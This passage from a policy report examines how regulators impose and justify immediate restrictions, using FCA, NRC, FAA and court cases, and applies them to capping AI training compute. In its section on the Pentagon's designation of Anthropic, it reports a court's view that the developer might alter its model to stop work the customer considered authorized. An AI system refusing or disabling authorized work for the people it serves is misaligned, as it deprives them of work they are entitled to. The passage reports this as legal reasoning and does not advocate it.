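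The FCA had restricted Nvayo under separate regulations on electronic money, but the test came from a case under the 2000 Act, the Upper Tribunal's *Sussex Independent Financial Advisers Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2019). In that case, the FCA had removed all of an advice firm's permitted activities from July 8, 2019. The firm had not paid £447,419 that an ombudsman had awarded to former clients, and it appeared insolvent, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Upper Tribunal dismisses application by financial advisers firm*. The tribunal refused to suspend the restriction on July 25, 17 days after it took effect, whereas Nvayo got its ruling nearly six months after the first notice.

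A frontier developer would find this test even harder to meet. Nvayo could correct its client files and have an expert check them. A developer would have to show that restoring a model posed no significant danger, and current tests cannot reliably prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Almost every immediate restriction would therefore last until the full hearing, by which time the model might be obsolete. An AI law that borrowed the UK procedure should make the regulator justify keeping an emergency restriction beyond the first few weeks, or guarantee the developer an early hearing.

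## When a restriction is a remedy and when it is a punishment

A regulator might stop a company from taking new customers because the company's current faults could hurt them, or because the company broke the rules two years ago. The two orders could use identical words, but the law treats them differently. The first is remedial because it removes a present or future risk, and a regulator can often impose it immediately on evidence of the risk alone. The second is punitive because it penalizes past misconduct, and the regulator usually has to prove the misconduct and give the company a fuller chance to defend itself before imposing it.

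A developer that persuaded a judge to treat a compute cap as a punishment rather than a remedy could gain months of unrestricted training, so developers have reason to contest the label.

### Two UK powers to impose the same ban

UK financial law has separate powers for remedy and punishment. The FCA can impose a requirement on a firm under section 55L without proving a breach, as its use of that section against Binance showed. Section 206A of the same Act, in *Part XIV Disciplinary Measures* (2024), lets the FCA impose a similar restriction only if it considers that the firm has broken a regulatory requirement.

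*The power to impose a suspension, restriction, condition, limitation or disciplinary prohibition*, an FCA handbook chapter last updated in April 2026, gives deterrence as the main purpose of these measures. When the FCA needs to protect consumers from a firm, it changes or cancels the firm's permission instead.

| | Section 55L requirement | Section 206A restriction |
|---|---|---|
| What the FCA must find | One of several grounds, including likely failure to meet minimum standards | A breach |
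| When it starts | Immediately, if the FCA reasonably considers this necessary | After a warning notice, a decision notice and any tribunal case, unless the firm settles |
| How long it lasts | No fixed limit | Up to 12 months |
| What ends it | The FCA agrees to lift it | The end date, unless the FCA lifts it sooner |

Bank of Beirut's UK subsidiary faced both a remedial ban and a punitive one, covering much the same customers. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2015), officials examined 15 of the bank's customer files in 2011 and found inadequate checks against money laundering in every one. They told the bank to repair all its files and gave it a wider plan for improving its controls. In 2012, the bank gave the regulator five inaccurate accounts of its progress on that plan. A draft of one report stated that staff had not finished the required tests, but the final version omitted this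 after a senior manager suggested changes. When officials returned in March 2013, eight of the 12 files they reviewed were still below standard.

That May, the bank agreed at the FCA's request not to open accounts for new customers from high-risk countries until it had repaired every file. This was an undertaking rather than a section 55L requirement, but it had the same protective purpose. The bank finished the repairs in October, and the FCA released it from the undertaking.

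In March 2015, more than 16 months later, the FCA fined the bank £2.1 million and used section 206A to stop it from taking new customers from high-risk countries for 126 days. The bank had already fixed its files and added compliance staff. The FCA described the new ban as a disciplinary measure for misconduct between 2011 and 2013, and said this was the second time it had used such powers to punish a firm.

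The FCA would have imposed a 180-day ban but took off 30% because the bank settled early. That discount is strong evidence that the ban was punitive, because settling early saves the regulator work but doesn't make the bank's customers less likely to launder money.

Sonali Bank (UK) received a similar sanction the following year. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2016) fined it £3,250,600 and barred it from accepting deposits from new customers for 168 days, reduced from 240. The bank had neglected its money-laundering controls for nearly four years and had waited at least seven weeks to report a suspected fraud. It had already chosen to stop taking deposits from new retail customers, so the ban probably changed little in practice. One of the FCA's reasons for the sanction was that standards at other small banks still needed to improve despite its earlier cases. Improving standards at other banks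 is a reasonable aim for a punishment, but it would be a poor justification for a restriction meant to address the danger from one firm.

A remedial restriction can be as harsh as a punitive one. Binance's UK firm spent 23 months under its section 55L requirements, nearly twice the maximum for a punitive restriction under section 206A. A regulator with both powers may be tempted to punish with the remedial one, because it is faster, needs less proof and can last longer.

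Punitive restrictions could still be useful in AI. The FCA is more likely to use one when a breach has improved a firm's competitive position. If a developer skipped safety tests to release a model before its rivals, a fine might cost it less than the early release earned. Banning it from signing new business customers for three months would remove some of that advantage.

### How to tell a remedy from a punishment

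Suppose a developer hides a test showing that its model can help attackers break into computer networks. The regulator could ban larger training runs until an outside team repeats the test and the developer changes how it reports results. That ban would be remedial, because it responds to a danger that still exists and the developer can end the ban by fixing the problem. If the regulator instead banned larger runs for nine months because the concealment was serious, the ban would be punitive, since it would continue even if the developer fixed everything in the first week.

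A restriction is probably meant to address a risk if the regulator would have imposed the same terms on a company that had the same fault without any misconduct. This test is more revealing than the regulator's stated purpose, because officials can describe almost any punishment as protection. If the terms depend on how dishonest the company was, they are probably at least partly a punishment, although dishonesty can also be evidence of risk, because it gives the regulator less reason to trust the company's next report.

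A fixed term usually suggests that a restriction is a punishment, especially if officials calculate the term from the seriousness of the breach. But a fixed term can also be remedial if the regulator needs that long to watch for a relapse, as with the five years of outside assessments at Davis-Besse.

Many orders will both remedy and punish. An AI regulator might ban larger training runs until the developer passes a test, with a minimum of six months. If the developer could pass after two months, the other four would need a separate justification. The regulator could avoid this problem by punishing the developer with a fine and ending the restriction when the developer passes the test.

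### Notice and a chance to comply in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act has no general test for separating remedies from punishments, but it protects license holders from some sudden enforcement. Under Section 558(c), an agency can withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a license only if, before starting proceedings, it gave the holder written notice of the relevant facts and a chance to comply. The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

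That list does not include modifying a license. The omission looks deliberate, because the Act's definition of licensing, in section 551, does mention modification. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court said that courts generally presume Congress acts on purpose when it uses particular words in one section of a law and omits them from another. On that reading, an AI regulator could add a compute cap to a license without first giving the developer a chance to comply, although other laws and the Constitution might still require some process.

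The developer's best reply would be that a severe enough condition amounts to a suspension. A court should probably agree if the condition capped the size of training runs at zero. A cap at the size of the developer's last run would be harder to call a suspension, because the company could keep training models. There seems to be no leading appellate decision on where a modification becomes a suspension, so a new statute should settle the question.

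Courts have enforced the rule where it clearly applies. In *Anchustegui v. Department of Agriculture* (2001), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a rancher because the Forest Service had acted against his grazing permit without first giving him proper notice and a chance to comply. But in *City of West Chicago v. NRC* (1983), which concerned an amendment to a license for handling nuclear material, the Seventh Circuit held that section 558(c) does not by itself entitle anyone to a formal, trial-like hearing.

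Courts also disagree about willfulness. The Seventh Circuit has treated careless disregard of a legal requirement as willful, while the Fourth Circuit has required an intentional wrong or gross neglect of a known duty. A developer that repeatedly missed warnings about its security could lose its chance to comply under the Seventh Circuit's definition but keep it under the Fourth's.

### Due process and an immediate compute cap

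The US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking property without due process. The Supreme Court has long held that officials cannot take away an issued license without it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out three factors for deciding how much process someone is due: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake and the likely value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

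The case concerned George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped. The Court held that officials did not have to give him an oral hearing first, because he could respond in writing, the decision depended largely on medical reports, and he could get back pay if he won later.

A frontier developer would have a strong interest in avoiding a mistaken compute cap, though a cap would usually leave it free to sell existing models and train smaller ones. A company that missed a model generation because of a mistake couldn't recover the lost time, unlike Eldridge, who could recover his money. The company might also have to keep paying for chips it could not fully use.

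Officials can measure compute quite accurately, so they are unlikely to be wrong about whether a planned run exceeds the cap. They could easily be wrong, however, about whether the developer's safeguards failed or whether a larger model would make the failure more dangerous. Even a short written exchange could catch some of these mistakes.

The government's interest in acting before a hearing depends on the training schedule. If the developer planned to start a dangerous run tomorrow, waiting several weeks for a hearing might defeat the purpose of the cap. If the run was six months away, the regulator would lose little by hearing the company first. A court would probably accept an immediate cap in the first case, particularly if the regulator allowed a written response within days, but it should be much more skeptical in the second.

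A prompt hearing after the restriction takes effect would strengthen the regulator's case. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against the state because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before winning his case. An AI developer could also win too late to avoid the harm if its hearing came after a competitor's release.

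### When an American court treats a sanction as a penalty

The federal government generally has five years to bring a case for a civil "fine, penalty, or forfeiture". When an agency acts later than that, courts have to decide whether the restriction it imposed counts as a penalty. In *Johnson v. SEC* (1996), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had suspended Patricia Johnson from supervisory work for six months. She had managed a brokerage branch where an employee stole customers' money, and the SEC started its case more than five years after the events.

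The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the suspension was a penalty and came too late. The SEC had based it on Johnson's past failure to supervise and gave little attention to whether she was still a danger or had become competent. The suspension also went beyond repairing the harm to customers. The judges indicated that it would have looked less like a punishment if the SEC had focused more on her current fitness.

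In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to disgorgement, an order to give up money gained by breaking the law. It unanimously treated a $34.9 million order as a penalty because courts imposed such orders for offenses against the public, used them to deter others, and did not always give the money to victims. An order that punishes can count as a penalty even if it also has a remedial purpose, as the SEC thought disgorgement did.

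Courts have been more willing to allow orders that look to the future. In *SEC v. Gentile* (2019), the Third Circuit held that an injunction is not a penalty if a court properly issues it to prevent future harm. Together, these cases give an AI regulator a practical reason to collect current evidence. A regulator that discovered in 2034 that a developer had hidden a dangerous test in 2027 might be too late to impose a punitive ban, but it could still require new safeguards if the same reporting system was still in use.

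A sanction can be a penalty for one legal purpose and not for another. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute bankers whom a federal regulator had already fined and barred from banking. The bankers argued that prosecution would punish them twice for the same offense. The Court held that Congress had intended the fines and bans to be civil, and that only the clearest proof would justify treating them as criminal punishment. So even if a compute cap counted as a penalty under the five-year limit, the developer would not automatically get the protections of a criminal trial.

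Fines raise a different problem, because the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases about money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that defendants had this right when the SEC sought civil penalties for securities fraud, so the agency could not impose those penalties through its own in-house judges. The Court reasoned that a fine meant to punish or deter resembles the remedies that courts of law traditionally imposed.

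The Court limited the practical reach of that ruling on June 4, 2026, when it voted 8–1 to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's system for fining phone companies. The commission had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. According to CNA's *US Supreme Court backs FCC in clash with wireless carriers over fines*, the companies argued that the commission's findings damaged their reputations before a court had heard their case.

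The Supreme Court upheld the commission's power to fine because the commission couldn't make anyone pay. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026) explains that a company can ignore the fine, and the government must then sue to collect it in a new trial, where the commission's factual findings do not bind the jury. According to TV Technology's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Levy Fines*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution does not fix when a jury must become involved, as long as a party can demand one before a final decision on its legal obligations.

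Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with much of this but thought AT&T and Verizon deserved relief. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026) reports his objection that the commission's orders had demanded payment within 30 days, so the companies had paid believing they had to. If an AI regulator's first decision on a fine isn't binding, the regulator should tell the developer so.

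Unlike these fines, a compute cap would legally bind the developer from the day it took effect. The developer still might not have a right to a jury, because an order to stop an activity resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally issued without juries. *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, and the Court did not decide whether the SEC also needed a jury to ban Jarkesy from working in the industry. Congress could probably let an AI regulator impose caps through its own procedures while sending disputed fines to court. A cap that served only to punish would be easier to challenge.

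### Punishment under European human rights law

In Europe, the main question is whether a sanction amounts to a criminal charge under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. If it does, the accused gets additional protections such as the presumption of innocence. The European Court of Human Rights set out the test in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case brought by Dutch soldiers whom the army had disciplined. The Court considers how national law classifies the offense, the nature of the offense, and the nature and severity of the possible penalty.

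A government can't avoid Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights by calling a punishment administrative. In *Grande Stevens and Others v. Italy* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights treated sanctions from Italy's financial regulator as criminal because of their severity and purpose, even though Italian law classified them as administrative. The court could treat a very large fine on an AI developer the same way.

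License restrictions are less likely to count as criminal sanctions. *Tre Traktörer AB v. Sweden* (1989) concerned a restaurant that lost its alcohol license after officials found irregularities in its bookkeeping. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that the measure was severe but held that it was not a criminal sanction. Although the decision to revoke the license was connected to the company's conduct, the main question was whether the company was suitable to sell alcohol. The court also found that Sweden had not violated the company's property rights, given the public interest in controlling alcohol.

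Sweden still lost on another point, because its law allowed the company to appeal only to administrative authorities. The license affected the company's civil rights, so Article 6 entitled it to have a court review the decision. A European AI regulator could therefore defend an emergency restriction as remedial and still have to give the developer access to an independent court.

Section 206A is harder to classify than the Swedish decision because the FCA openly uses it to deter. But it applies only to regulated firms, so it looks more like professional discipline than criminal law. The classification matters less in practice because firms have the right to go to the Upper Tribunal.

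### Pretext and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

These tests depend on officials giving their real reasons. A regulator could use a genuine safety concern as a pretext for punishing a company that had criticized the government. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. Courts rarely reject a stated reason on this ground, and officials can usually cite some legitimate one.

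The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard these cases can be, although the government was acting as a customer and no license was involved. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon could then remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work.

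The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk separately under two laws, and the courts have reached different results. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing the government (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News story).

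On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon had made it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law on risks in government purchasing. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to keep it from doing national security work that the Pentagon considered authorized. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law did not require a bad motive.

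The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling gives officials almost unchecked power over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company a week later. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination, and argued that the Pentagon had found its reasons after the announcement.

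That sequence is good but not conclusive evidence of pretext. A department that relies on a model has a real interest in knowing whether the supplier might disable it at a critical moment. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by choosing another supplier. It is harder to explain why officials needed to denounce the company publicly before completing the required review. The most plausible reading may be that officials had a real operational concern and also wanted to punish the company, which would also help explain why two courts disagreed about the same dispute.

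On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the California judge's permanent injunction covers only the other designation.

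A licensing law could make this kind of dispute less likely by keeping the regulator separate from the agencies that buy AI, so that a developer's refusal of a government contract played no part in decisions about its license. It could also require officials to finish their written findings before announcing an order, except in an emergency. The Center for American Progress, which accepts that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model. Disclosure would also help regulators who impose a justified restriction after a public fight with a company, because they will need evidence that outsiders can check.

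## How caps on output and growth have worked in other industries

A cap lets a company keep operating below a limit while it fixes a fault or the regulator resolves a doubt. Regulators have capped the heat a reactor produces, the number of aircraft a factory builds and the kinds of customers a bank accepts. The Federal Reserve also capped Wells Fargo's total assets from 2018 to 2025.

Some of these caps were much easier to enforce than others. A nuclear plant in Maine adjusted to its power limit within days. Three British financial firms broke their customer limits thousands of times and took months or years to work out the full extent of the breaches.

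### Maine Yankee

The Maine Yankee reactor's 1972 license allowed it to produce up to 2,440 megawatts of heat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later raised the limit in steps, and it reached 2,700 megawatts in 1989. To run at that level, the operator needed calculations showing that the emergency systems could keep the fuel cool if a pipe broke and the reactor lost cooling water.

On December 4, 1995, the NRC received allegations that the operator's contractor had knowingly done inadequate calculations and that the operator had misrepresented them. A week later, an NRC team spent four days at the contractor's offices with two state observers. According to the NRC's order, printed in the Federal Register (1996), the contractor had used a computer program to model small pipe breaks, but the operator had not met the conditions the NRC set when it approved the program in 1989. The operator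 had not shown that the program could reliably predict the temperature of the fuel's metal casing for every size of small break.

The plant was already shut for repairs. On December 22, 1995, the operator promised to restart it only at reduced power, and on January 3, 1996, the NRC made that promise binding through a confirmatory order with immediate effect. The process took 30 days. The NRC left the allegations of wrongdoing for a separate investigation, so it could limit the risk without first deciding who was to blame.

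The order capped power at 2,440 megawatts, the level in the original license. NRC staff had good reason to trust that level because an earlier calculation, made with approved methods, showed that even at 2,630 megawatts the casing's temperature after a small break would peak at 1,348°F, far below the legal limit of 2,200°F.

A second cap limited the normal air pressure inside the containment building to 2 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, down from 3. Its margin was much thinner. Starting from 2 pounds, a serious accident would raise the pressure to a calculated 54.8 pounds, just under the building's design limit of 55. The staff were somewhat reassured by a test in which the building had withstood 63 pounds.

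Each cap would last until the NRC had reviewed and approved a specific analysis. The power cap required a new analysis of small breaks at up to 2,700 megawatts. The pressure cap required an analysis that accounted for changes to the plant and showed that pressure in an accident would stay within the design limit. The operator therefore knew what it had to produce, although the NRC still decided whether the work was good enough.

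NRC (1997), a letter from the agency's chairman with an inspection report attached, describes how the plant applied the caps. The power cap required new procedures and briefings but no new equipment. The operator placed the order directly behind the operating license in the plant's reference manuals and briefed all licensed reactor operators before their first shift. When managers found one who had missed the briefing, they kept that person off the shift until the briefing was done. For the pressure cap, staff reset the control room alarm from 3 pounds to 2.

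NRC inspectors watched the restart around the clock from January 10 to January 16 and checked the new procedures themselves. The reactor reached 90% of its former maximum on January 22 and stayed there. Inspectors also visited the contractor that month to check the calculations behind the restart.

Henry Myers, a critic of the decision, asked the NRC what analysis showed that a 10% cut in power made up for the missing safety calculations, and whether the order restricted the plant or relaxed the rules. The chairman, Shirley Jackson, replied that the order had clearly restricted the plant and had not waived any requirement. She added that no documents showed how the commissioners had considered the order, because their discussions with staff were oral and unrecorded.

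Myers had a point, because the plant did not meet the rules on January 3 and the order let it run anyway. The operator later estimated a peak temperature of less than 1,760°F after a small break, which supported the NRC's judgment. But a cap also permits operation with an unresolved fault, so a regulator should record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The plant never returned to full power. According to an NRC press release, an NRC assessment team found adequate safety margins at 2,440 megawatts, but the operator did not show that 2,700 was safe. Jackson blamed the plant's weaknesses on pressure to contain costs and on complacency. The reactor shut down in December 1996, and the operator agreed not to restart it without the agency's consent (NRC 1996). The operator retired the plant in August 1997.

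NRC's *EA-96-299* (1998), the letter that set out the final penalties, describes faults unrelated to the power level. A cut wire would have stopped an emergency pump from starting automatically, and apparently nobody had noticed it for five years. Thirty instruments in the containment building were not qualified to work underwater, although an accident could flood them. The cap had reduced the risk from one doubtful calculation, but the plant ran for most of 1996 with other serious defects.

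The letter also states that the original fault had no actual safety consequence, because large pipe breaks, which the operator had analyzed separately, set the plant's limits. The NRC's investigators had considered the main violations willful, but its staff concluded that they came from poor judgment. The agency imposed no fine, partly because the plant had closed and its owner ran no others. Waiting to establish intent would have taken the NRC more than two years.

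### San Onofre

In January 2012, a tube leaked in a recently replaced steam generator at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in Southern California. The operator, Southern California Edison, quickly shut down Unit 3, and Unit 2 was also out of service. On March 27, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent Edison a confirmatory action letter. According to the NRC's page *Confirmatory Action Letter*, Edison had to find out why the tubes were wearing so badly, correct the problem, and propose inspections or operating limits before restarting either reactor.

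Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power. The unit's license required the tubes to remain sound across the full range of normal operation, including full power. In April 2013, Edison asked the NRC to change those terms for one fuel cycle and write the 70% limit into the license.

Inspectors could have monitored a 70% power limit at San Onofre as easily as they had monitored the 90% limit at Maine Yankee, but the 70% limit was harder to defend. Maine Yankee had returned to a level its original license allowed, whereas San Onofre's limit depended on Edison's explanation of new damage in new equipment.

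The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the NRC was changing the license through the action letter without offering the public hearing that a license amendment requires. On May 13, 2013, a licensing board partly agreed, ruling that this particular process was in effect a license amendment proceeding, according to an NRC news release (*ASLB*, 2013).

On June 7, the day petitions for review of the ruling were due, Edison told NRC staff that it would not restart the plant. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), the commissioners then vacated the board's ruling because the dispute was no longer live. They expressed no view on whether the board was right, and noted that unreviewed board decisions don't bind later boards anyway.

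The legal question is therefore still open. An operator can promise by letter to stay below its licensed limit. It is much less clear that a letter is enough when the company meets its license terms only if the agency reads them as applying to reduced output. An AI statute should specify when an agreed cap counts as a license amendment and who can then ask for a hearing. San Onofre had been offline for almost 17 months when Edison gave up on restarting it, and neither reactor ever ran under the proposed cap.

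### Boeing's 737 MAX

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. On January 24, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aircraft manufacturing, announced that it would not let Boeing expand MAX production until it was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality problems. This capped production at 38 aircraft a month, while Boeing had been planning for about 50.

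Finished airliners are easy to count because each one has a serial number and needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The regulator still has to specify whether it is counting aircraft built or aircraft delivered, because Boeing had a stock of completed aircraft and could deliver more than 38 in a month without building more than 38.

For more than a year, the cap restricted Boeing's plans more than its output. The company slowed its assembly line to deal with defects, and a strike then stopped production for weeks in the fall of 2024. Boeing did not steadily produce the permitted 38 planes a month until around mid-2025.

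The number of aircraft Boeing built could show whether it was obeying the cap but not whether its manufacturing had improved, so the FAA and Boeing also tracked measures such as hours spent redoing work, parts shortages, workers' proficiency, and unfinished jobs that moved down the line with the aircraft. In October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the FAA allowed Boeing to increase production to 42 aircraft a month. A modest increase like this lets a regulator check whether quality holds before it allows more. Maine Yankee's order, by contrast, provided for a return from 90% to full power in one step.

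### Banks that took high-risk customers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used voluntary requirements to stop three fast-growing firms, Starling, Monzo and CB Payments, from serving high-risk customers. Starling and Monzo are banks that operate mainly through apps. CB Payments, part of the Coinbase group, lets British customers hold money for buying cryptocurrency. The FCA had found weak controls against money laundering at each firm and wanted to keep the riskiest customers out while the firm fixed those controls.

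| Firm | Period of the breaches | Extent of the breaches | Total fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | September 2021 to November 2023 | 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers | £28,959,426 |
| Monzo | August 2020 to June 2022 | More than 33,000 breaches | £21,091,300 |
| CB Payments | October 2020 to October 2023 | 13,416 customers accepted or served | £3,503,546 |

The FCA fined Starling and Monzo for wider failings in their controls as well as for breaking the cap, so the fines do not show the penalty for breaking the cap alone. The FCA calculated that Starling had earned only £900,000 from its prohibited customers.

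Starling's requirement took effect on September 17, 2021. It barred the bank from opening new accounts for "high risk" and "higher risk" customers, and 20 further provisions defined which activities and characteristics counted as higher risk. The bank added some checks, such as manual review of applicants with identity documents from certain countries, but did not formally monitor whether they worked.

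In July 2022, Starling discovered that a faulty control had let 294 people open new accounts after the bank had removed them over suspected financial crime. It fixed the fault within a day but waited more than a month to tell the FCA. By December, an internal review had found thousands of prohibited accounts.

Consultants later found that nobody had told the engineers who had to change Starling's systems about the requirement. Senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for it, and internal auditors did not learn of it until late 2022. Some of the information managers received covered how to reduce or remove the requirement rather than how to comply with it. Daily tests began in January 2023, 16 months after the requirement took effect. Breaches then fell sharply, but Starling did not report a month without one until April 2024. The requirement was still in force when the FCA fined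 the bank that September. Fortune's *UK challenger bank Starling hit with 29 million fine* (2024) repeats the period the FCA gave for the breaches.

Monzo accepted a similar requirement on August 5, 2020. Published counts of its breaches differ slightly. Jones (2025), in *FCA fines Monzo £21m for failings in financial crime controls*, reports that Monzo signed up more than 34,000 high-risk customers. Linklaters' *FCA fines Monzo 21m for failing to ensure its financial crime systems* separates more than 33,000 breaches from more than 34,000 instances in which the bank applied its controls incorrectly. Linklaters' version is more useful because a customer let through by a faulty check may turn out to be permitted.

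Monzo's wider procedures made the job harder because they did not specify when a high-risk customer needed extra checks or define a politically exposed person, such as a senior official who might be a target for bribery. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025) reports that the FCA added £10 million to its calculation of the fine to deter breaches of such requirements. According to the FCA, the fine would have been £30,130,475 if Monzo had not settled.

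The FCA lifted Monzo's requirement in February 2025, four and a half years after imposing it. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, attributes the decision to significant improvements in the bank's controls. So a company that has broken a cap can still have it lifted by fixing the underlying fault, even before it has paid its fine.

CB Payments is the most instructive case because the FCA and the company worded the restriction so carefully. The FCA suggested it in July 2020. The firm signed up ordinary customers automatically and could not block people based on risk alone, so the two sides spent three months agreeing on a definition of "high-risk" that the firm's software could apply. The requirement took effect on October 30.

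According to the FCA, the company then gave its engineers incomplete instructions that lacked the latest version of the text. They built an automatic flag to block high-risk customers, but testing was inadequate and the design missed some products customers could use to move money. The flag also mishandled customers who transferred from other Coinbase companies. When the group later introduced new trading systems, nobody made sure the flag worked there.

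CB Payments found some breaches soon after the requirement started, but it did not formally review its controls for two years, and repeated, serious breaches went undiscovered for almost as long. About 31% of the prohibited customers deposited a total of roughly $24.9 million. Only a tiny share of the about 3.9 million customers the firm took on during the period were prohibited, so a spot check of a few hundred accounts could easily have found no breaches.

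### Meters, counts and categories

Maine Yankee's control room already displayed the quantities that the NRC had capped, and an inspector could read the same instruments as the operator. Checking Boeing's cap meant counting aircraft, which are hard to hide. The FCA's limits depended on thousands of separate judgments about people, and a prohibited account looked like any other until someone examined the customer who held it. The FCA needed the firms' own records to count the breaches.

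Precise wording made surprisingly little difference. Starling's requirement was detailed, and CB Payments had helped to write its own, but both firms failed when they had to turn a legal category into working software and check the results. Maine Yankee's managers made sure operators knew about the cap before starting a shift, while Starling's engineers built systems for months before they heard about the firm's requirement.

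Regulators can make category-based restrictions safer to use by requiring a company to test its controls before the restriction starts and again whenever it changes an affected product. They could also require the company to name one executive responsible for the restriction and report the number of breaches every week. Daily testing cut Starling's breaches without any substantial change to the terms, which suggests that starting the tests earlier would have prevented most of them.

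A simpler limit is sometimes better. The FCA has stopped other firms from taking any new customers, so a single new account would show a breach. An AI regulator worried about misuse could ban a developer from serving "high-risk users", which would leave the developer to classify millions of people, or it could stop all new sign-ups for the model in question. The second rule would be far easier to check, but it would also turn away many people who posed no danger, so it makes most sense as a short measure while the developer builds and tests a narrower restriction.

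## Capping training compute

A compute cap limits a physical quantity, so it is more like Maine Yankee's power limit than the British banks' limits on high-risk customers. But the total compute used to train a model has to be calculated, because no gauge in a data center displays it, and the result depends on which work counts as training. An enforceable cap must therefore specify how to count compute as well as how much is allowed.

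The best starting points for a cap are laws that use compute thresholds for other purposes. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties such as reporting on developers above a compute threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same, but none of them forbids a larger run. A cap needs tighter definitions than these thresholds because a mistake could stop a lawful run or let a dangerous one finish, while a mistake about a threshold usually means unnecessary paperwork or a missing report.

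### Two ways to count operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. The term is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, sets out two ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the model's design. A dense language model uses all its parameters, which are mostly weights, to process every token (a word or piece of a word). For such a model:

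training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, breaks the factor of six into about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only the active ones count. If a model has two trillion parameters but uses 200 billion for each token, the correct compute estimate is a tenth of what the full parameter count would give.

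The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

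100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first formula gives the same total for a dense model with one trillion parameters and 52 trillion training tokens. This cluster would reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP after 29 days. A regulator that received only quarterly reports could learn of the breach two months late.

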